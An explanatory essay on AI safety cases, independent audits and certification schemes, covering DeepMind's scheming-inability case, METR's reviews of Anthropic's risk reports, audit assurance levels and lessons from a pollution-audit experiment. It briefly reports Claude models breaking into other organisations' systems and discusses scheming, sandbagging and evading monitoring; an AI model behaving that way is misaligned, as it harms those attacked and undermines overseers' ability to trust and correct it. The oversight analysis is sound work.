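Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have left out most of the practice behind it. In the work they reviewed, developers generally write the case after the model has been built, and argue that the model is safe to release because tests have found nothing dangerous. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step in that process.

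In established practice, a safety case starts with hazards, the possible sources of harm. Engineers first try to remove each hazard, then reduce the risk from those they can't remove. They record what they did and what risk remains in a hazard log, and a named person decides whether to accept that risk. Before building anything, the maker of the example assistant might note that the app could favour clinics that pay for referrals, and could remove this hazard by refusing referral fees. A test run just before release could only measure how biased the recommendations were.

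The range of hazards considered is also narrow. One influential approach counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault in a model counts as a hazard only if it could cause harm on that scale. Under this definition, the example assistant would hardly need a safety case.

Their criticism is convincing, although records of careful development are probably weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft. Removing dangerous material from the training data is sensible, for example, but the developer still has to test the model to find out how much it helped.

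Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit AI safety cases so far. In it, the company claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used internally, cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasons that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

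Six reviewers examined that case, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests moderately supported a narrow claim, that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed. The tests only weakly supported the claim that matters, that the model lacks the abilities in real use. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of tasks, and nobody had ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly. It was also unclear whether employees would use the model with tools or a longer memory that the tests left out.

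The reviewers also disputed the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad code. Neither failure involved concealment. CrowdStrike is a good example because a hostile model with permission to send out updates could do the same on purpose. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

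To its credit, DeepMind listed several doubts about its own argument, but it did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to deploy or had written it only as research.

### Understanding the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case is no longer decent evidence that the people behind it understand their system. They could once hardly have written one without that understanding, but companies now make safety decisions in a hurry, and an AI model can write a coherent case that nobody at the company has thought through. The paper calls a good case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding.

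It proposes that whoever approves a release also sign a personal understanding statement. The signatory should be able to explain the case, follow its reasoning, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the signatory does not understand and says whether the decision depends on it. In the example, the assistant's chief executive could reasonably leave the statistics of planted errors to a statistician, but one who can't predict how the case would change if an insurer gave the app to its older members should not approve the release.

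The paper tries the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and which wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp hoped to reuse DeepMind's safety case, but that case relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. It also covered harms far above RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. The paper repeats the finding that DeepMind's tests gave weak support for inability, but Barrett led both projects, so this is not independent confirmation.

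By the end, the team had listed 18 doubts about RobotCorp's own case, many of them unresolved, and had changed the decision from using the agent to paying for better controls and more evidence. That is a useful result from a paper exercise. However, nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed, so it is unclear whether they would expose an executive who had only rehearsed the answers.

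The maker of the example assistant also licenses its model, so it would have the same problem as RobotCorp. It would need the developer to document the conditions under which the model's safety claims hold and the known ways the model fails. Suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already provide such documentation, but Barrett and colleagues say that frontier AI developers do not.

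### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but the company treats these as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines at least apply before a model is finished, which partly answers Feakins and colleagues.

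According to Bu's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents should cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors it during training. Another member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and the company should have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines it.

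A compulsory dissent report is better than asking colleagues whether they have concerns. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines as reported don't set a level of risk at which anyone must use a veto.

### When the conclusion comes first

In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for it. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety", and had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had been flying for about 30 years.

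An AI company has stronger reasons to fall into it. By the time somebody writes the safety case, the company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and announced a launch date. Even honest staff will tend to notice evidence that supports the release and explain away the rest. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, therefore wants developers to publish reports on how large the risks are instead of arguments that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is objecting to bad safety cases.

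That reply only partly succeeds. Dated entries in a hazard log make it harder to invent a justification afterwards, because an outsider can see which doubts came up early and what happened to them. But the company still wants to conclude that its product is safe enough. A case with no open doubts should worry a regulator more than one with several, since the easiest way to make an argument tidy is to leave out the awkward facts.

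A better remedy is to pay people to find flaws in the argument. The reviewers of DeepMind's case set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote it. Suppose 30% of the cases companies submit contain a fatal flaw. If reviewers find 80% of these flaws, a case that passes review has about an 8% chance of containing one. If friendly reviewers find only 20%, the chance is about 26%. A regulator could estimate the share its reviewers find by planting flaws in some cases, much as a testing body plants wrong answers to check its graders.

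Reviewers who are paid to find flaws have biases too. If they earn a fee for every flaw, they will submit dozens of trivial ones and may stretch an example to make it fit, as with Knight Capital. A fixed fee would be better, with a bonus for any doubt that a separate judge thinks would change the decision. Reviewers also need time. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months, with little help from the company. The maker of an app that changes every week would have to keep one case open and send reviewers only the claims that an update affects.

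Attacking a case doesn't make its numbers more accurate. The 95% figures for the graders and the test results come from statistics, but the 95% for "nothing else matters" is an opinion. Multiplying these figures together produces a result that looks more scientific than it is. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. The reviewers of DeepMind's case used words such as "weak" and "moderate" partly because probabilities would have been too subjective. Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with a panel of AI models to try to make such estimates more reproducible, but models that share a blind spot can make the same mistake every time.

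Rough numbers are still useful for deciding which doubt to work on. If the testing body is 99% sure of the graders but only 70% sure that the test conversations resemble real ones, perfecting the graders would barely improve the case. The maker should pay to find out how people with unrecognised heart attacks describe their symptoms before it pays for another 10,000 test conversations.

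## Independent audits and how much they can confirm

A reviewer can challenge only what the company puts in its safety case. The maker of the example assistant can leave out how many times it ran the heart-attack test before it got a good score, which updates it rushed out, and what its engineers complained about. An audit is an independent examination of a company's claims and practices that uses this kind of non-public information.

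*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI companies. They know the work well, but their organisations would benefit from more demand for it.

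### Why publication is not enough

If the maker put all its evidence online, the test conversations would no longer be secret and would be useless for testing the next update. Fraudsters could study which attacks on the payment software had come closest to working. Publication would also expose users' symptoms and the trade secrets of the developer that licenses the model to the maker. Brundage and colleagues think much of this secrecy is legitimate and expect it to increase. For example, a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and the public can't test either.

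Published evidence also takes expertise to interpret. If a company reports that graders found 5 misses in 12,600 conversations, readers need to know to ask how many misses the graders overlooked and whether this was the company's first attempt at the test. An auditor can ask both questions and check the answers against the raw logs, but someone who reads only the published summary usually can't find out whether the company withheld a worse result.

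Even with inside access, an auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. The public version of the example assistant might pass an audit while its maker sells an insurer another version with a weaker emergency filter, to reduce false alarms. Or the model and the filter might each work well alone, but the booking screen might hide the warning. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers decide what to release. Based on its own work, METR (2026) similarly thinks regular assessments of a company are much more promising for finding misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release.

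### The steps of an audit

| Step | What the auditor of the example assistant does | How the maker could bend the result |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Writes each claim precisely enough that it could turn out false | Offers only claims it knows are true |
| Agree scope and access | Signs a contract that names the versions, records and staff to examine | Leaves out the insurer's version, or delays access until just before launch |
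| Examine documents, systems and staff | Reads test logs and release decisions, inspects the filter, interviews engineers | Chooses the documents and coaches the engineers |
| Run tests | Runs new conversations and repeats some of the maker's own tests | Watches the tests and fixes only those cases |
| Correct factual errors | Shows the maker a draft and records its replies | Presses for softer wording and calls it a correction |
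| Publish conclusions | Gives the board the full report and the public a summary | Blocks the report, removes the worst evidence or quotes its one kind sentence |

A company probably has the most influence over an audit when it agrees the scope with the auditor, because the auditor never sees what the contract leaves out. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope if they find something worrying. Auditors would also write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can.

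Companies sometimes learn about their own failures while preparing for an audit. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A less scrupulous company could have kept quiet about the missed batch, and METR might never have known it existed.

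Showing the company a draft is reasonable because auditors do misread logs, but it also gives the company a chance to negotiate. One remedy is to publish what changed. In May 2026, METR released an original and an updated review of an Anthropic report on AI that automates research, with an appendix on the differences. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

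### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no problems, even if one spent three weeks questioning a chatbot and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell such audits apart.

The levels differ partly in how much of the model the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor sends questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and change the numbers inside the model. Gray-box access is in between and might include some of the model's internal signals. Auditors also need access to documents, such as incident reports and meeting minutes, and to people, such as the engineers who ran the tests.

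| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the documents, but no deliberate concealment |
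| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; past incidents; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and staff ignoring written policy, but not sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
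| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

An auditor at either of the first two levels can catch a company's mistakes but is much less likely to catch its lies. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. That confidence is reasonable if OpenAI answered honestly, but a dishonest company could have given the same answers.

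Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible within about six months. They said levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon.

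The main obstacle for auditors is showing that the company has left nothing out. If a developer has 100,000 AI chips and can account for 98% of them, the other 2,000 would be more than enough to retrain a copy of its model without the safeguards. Auditors would need reliable records of what every large group of chips was doing, and nobody can yet produce such records at that scale. Even reliable records would not stop an employee from carrying a model out on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers as one way to learn about things that leave no record.

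The evidence that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Arms control has the same difficulty, because an inspector who examines a warhead closely enough to know it is real may learn how to build one. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They let a company prove a statement about a secret system without revealing anything else about it, but they are still too slow for the largest models. A company can also switch off a safety feature in seconds, and at levels 3 and 4 the auditor has to notice important changes like this as they happen.

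### One claim at levels 1 and 2

Suppose the maker of the example assistant says it tested all 40 of last year's updates for missed heart attacks and released none that failed.

At level 1, the auditor reads the testing procedure, interviews the head of testing and gets a signed statement that staff followed the procedure. It then runs its own test conversations on the current version of the app, and the app does well. The auditor can truthfully report that it found no evidence against the claim, but it has tested only one update out of 40. If the maker skipped the test for four updates in the spring, the auditor would probably not find out.

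At level 2, the auditor could choose 10 of the 40 updates at random, ask for their complete logs, repeat some of the tests on stored copies of the app and question the engineers who released them. If the maker skipped a test on four of the 40 updates, there is a 70% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Checking 20 updates would raise the chance to 95%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the maker could leave out those four. Complete logs would also show whether the maker kept retaking a failed test until the app passed.

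If the maker instead forged the logs by inventing results for the four updates, all four could be in the sample and look normal. Repeating the tests would expose the forgery only if one of the updates was bad and the maker had kept a genuine copy of it. An engineer might admit what happened in an interview, but a level 2 auditor can't count on that.

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop frontier models, but the maker of the example assistant only licenses one. They say an audit of a company that licenses a model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. The maker's auditor could confirm how the maker tests updates, but would have to rely on the developer's account of how the model is likely to behave in untested situations.

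### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An October 2026 review shows how much an outside examination can add and how much it can leave open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment Anthropic knows about. The company concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

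Three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A level 1 audit goes further in one respect, because the auditor also runs tests. METR did know Anthropic's models from earlier work. In a March review, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete.

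The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers' agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds because their main reason weakens as models become more capable.

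They were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which affects how much anyone should learn from a favourable result. Suppose a reader is already 80% sure that the risk is low, and the assessment would find a low risk 90% of the time when the risk really is low. If it would also find a low risk 60% of the time when the risk is higher, a favourable result should make the reader only 86% sure. If it would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the same result should make the reader 97% sure.

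The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the case's best argument for audits, because even a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake from the report alone. The public still can't see the examples, so it has to trust METR's judgement of them.

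Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but didn't alter their conclusions. The criticism in the review supports their account. Even so, if companies can block reviews, the public can't tell how many unfavorable ones were blocked.

Anthropic changed its approach five days before the review appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the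 same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

METR published its first findings from deeper access on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research, a finding that a company has little reason to volunteer.

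METR learned much more from its new access than it could publish, because Anthropic could still redact confidential facts and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Even with the new access, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

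Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, questions whether METR is the right organisation for this job, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

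METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties don't determine its conclusions, although nobody can know what an evaluator without them would have written. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a release.

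### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Every auditor with deep access is another person who could leak a company's secrets or fall for a phishing email. Brundage and colleagues propose the precautions that companies take when they show sensitive records to a possible buyer during a merger. Auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, under contracts with penalties for leaks, and each could see only part of the sensitive material. Special hardware can also let an auditor test a model without copying it or revealing the test questions to the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

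These precautions seem good enough for levels 1 and 2, where auditors rarely need a copy of the model. Security is a much more serious objection to level 3. For the example assistant, the most sensitive material would be patients' conversations, which the auditor could read on the maker's premises with names removed.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. A company the size of Anthropic could easily afford any of these. A level 2 audit would cost the maker of the example assistant about $1 for each of its million users. A rival with 20,000 users would pay $50 per user, which is more than the cost of providing a well-tested app for four months at $12 a month. Automation may make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors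 may need to spend the savings on more thorough checks as AI becomes more dangerous. They also want every frontier developer to take part, so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to engage an auditor by the end of December. If each needed a team as large as METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 36 people who understand frontier models. Many people with this knowledge work for AI companies or own shares in them. Small audit firms may also decline to audit the riskiest systems, because a developer that disliked their findings could sue them for far more than they earned from the audit.

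Brundage and colleagues suggest teams that combine large professional firms with small specialist ones. Anthropic already uses the consulting firm Accenture, the biosecurity group SecureBio and METR. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, allowing people who have recently left AI companies to do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor, and giving careful auditors some legal protection. These ideas are sensible, but most will take longer than the companies have. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than auditors can properly carry out encourages them to cut corners.

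Until more auditors understand frontier models, the few who do should probably concentrate on the models' developers, because one good audit of a widely licensed model helps every product built on it. The maker of the example assistant could then use experts without that specialized knowledge for the rest of its audit. Emergency doctors can judge the advice, and an experienced software auditor can find out whether the maker tested all 40 updates.

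## Certificates, ratings and the independence of those who issue them

Most people who download the example assistant will never read an auditor's report about it. They are more likely to see a certificate or a badge that stands for one. A certificate is an independent body's statement that a product or organisation met set criteria.

Such statements can cover very different things. An examiner might certify that the app's maker follows certain procedures, such as keeping a list of risks that a named manager reviews. A tester might certify that the app gave enough acceptable answers on a particular day. An accountant might report that the maker's controls, such as a rule that two engineers approve every update, worked throughout the past year. An app that misses one heart attack in 20 could receive all three if the test didn't cover heart attacks.

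### What the main schemes examine

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Auditors from an accredited firm first read the organisation's documents and then check how well its AI management works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year.

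MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs a chatbot safety benchmark, points out that the standard doesn't specify how to measure whether a model stays within acceptable risk. The maker of the example assistant could decide that missing 5% of heart attacks is acceptable, write this down, review it every quarter and probably keep its certificate. The certificate would show that the maker keeps dated records, but it would be almost useless for choosing between two health apps from certified makers.

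The consortium's own benchmark, AILuminate, measures what a chatbot writes. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes an official test of 12,000 secret prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. The hazards include violent crime, self-harm, privacy breaches and specialist advice on subjects such as health. Software judges whether each answer breaks written rules, and the grade depends on whether the chatbot breaks them more or less often than a reference system, and by how much. The reference is a composite of the two small open-weight models that do best on the test, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

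The last column of this table assumes that the reference system gives bad answers to 2% of the prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers are bad | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate | 361 to 720 |
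| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 720 |

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. A chatbot that earns a Good with 300 bad answers would earn only a Fair with the same 300 if the small models improved and the reference rate fell to 1%. This keeps some pressure on companies to improve, but the lower four grades show how a chatbot compares with others, not whether it is safe enough. MLCommons blurs this difference by describing Good, on the same page, as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one, although a chatbot can easily be competitive in a field where none is acceptable.

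A chatbot with the top grade, Excellent, could still be a bad health app. The test consists of single messages, so it can't include a woman who mentions her aching back only in her fourth message. It doesn't score usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could be graded Excellent. A chatbot that gave 11 bad answers could also get that grade, even if all 11 were about health. MLCommons publishes a grade for each hazard, which would show that the bad answers were concentrated in health, but a company may advertise only the overall grade.

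In 2026 MLCommons announced a wider assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers will be able to run practice tests on a model while they tune it, and then run the official test. The consortium also plans a risk label for non-specialists and benchmarks for particular regions and industries. A good benchmark for health advice would help the woman with the tight chest much more than a general grade would.

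However, the practice prompts currently come from the same pool as the official ones, so tuning a chatbot on the practice prompts may raise its grade more than its safety. MLCommons advises against training on them and believes companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. But Meta's specially tuned entry in a public chatbot ranking suggests that a short-term incentive can be enough to make a company tune for the test.

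AILuminate grades conversation, but the example assistant also spends money. MLCommons (2026) has drafted a ladder of maturity levels for testing agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A certificate for agents, AIUC-1, already exists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from an audit firm that carries out the audits, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

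1. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the company fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic attempts to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools.
4. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds that the auditor must review the code, settings and logs of the agent that customers use.

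In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, partnered with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their joint offering pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. In a Type II report, the accountant judges whether the controls worked over a stated period, according to a guide by the software company Fini. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

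This pairing comes closest to what the example assistant needs, because it covers actions as well as words and somebody repeats the tests. It could still miss many mistakes. If the maker updates the app every week, about 12 of every 13 versions will reach customers between AIUC's tests. If AIUC makes 3,000 attacks, 500 for each of six kinds of risk, and none succeeds, one in 170 attacks of any given kind might still work. The accountant can confirm that two engineers approved each update, but not that they were right to approve it.

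The IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, is developing a method for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. A working group approved a first draft in April 2026, and the IEEE intends the method to support rating services and certificates. Assessors would give each system seven scores, including ones for safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. A rating service could publish only the average, which would be 8 out of 10 for an app that scored 2 on safety and 9 on everything else. Assessors can also choose criteria to suit local laws and values, so the same app might score well in one country and badly in another.

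### Who chooses and pays the examiner

In most certification schemes, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner. An examiner who fails a client may lose fees from that client and from some others who hear about it, while a reputation for leniency attracts business.

Companies gain from choosing their examiners even if every examiner is honest. Suppose each examiner would wrongly pass a dangerous app 10% of the time. A company that can hire up to five examiners in turn, and show customers only a favourable result, has a 41% chance of getting one.

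AIUC-1 involves more conflicts of interest, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to submit, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent". The maker of the example assistant could therefore submit its booking software and leave out the symptom advice. Schellman says it only assesses companies and doesn't advise them, which removes one conflict. But its clients still pay it, and AIUC tests agents that AIUC itself has just helped to fix.

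Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid the agencies to rate those securities, and could take their business to a more generous agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Honest mistakes could explain some of those ratings, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the fees also influenced ratings. In one agency, the staff who monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-minded staff who rated them. The other study compared two agencies' ratings of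 the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues also ran a field experiment that provides the best evidence here of what happens when somebody changes who chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditors, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

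The system had good safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

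In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system for the next two years. For the other group, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the factory and usually within a couple of weeks.
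- In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also took surprise readings at some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would look believable and attract little attention. Some very clean factories got these readings too, presumably because making up a number was cheaper than measuring one.

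| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges found there | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors still misreported pollution. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. The extra income alone can't explain it either, because a richer firm could have done better work everywhere.

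The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

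The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since an honest audit posed little risk to a factory slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, so the bonus probably helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If repeat readings were the only change, factories would still choose their auditors, so an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

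Auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges over a period longer than two years. The researchers very tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom.

### How to make AI auditors independent

Some AI audits would be as easy to check as a pollution reading. If the regulator keeps a copy of the example assistant, a second testing body can rerun a fifth of the heart-attack conversations and compare the results. Work such as judging a safety case is harder to check because two honest experts may disagree. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second opinion might then penalize one who noticed a real problem.

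The White House accord promises outside auditors but does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai notes in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A company could ask the firm that designed its controls to assess them, or agree with its auditor on a scope that omits its worst risk. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications that it already meets.

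She is right about the gap. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent reviews of auditors' work, but these remedies don't go far enough because the company would still choose and pay its auditor. The auditors in Gujarat's old system were also certified, and they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

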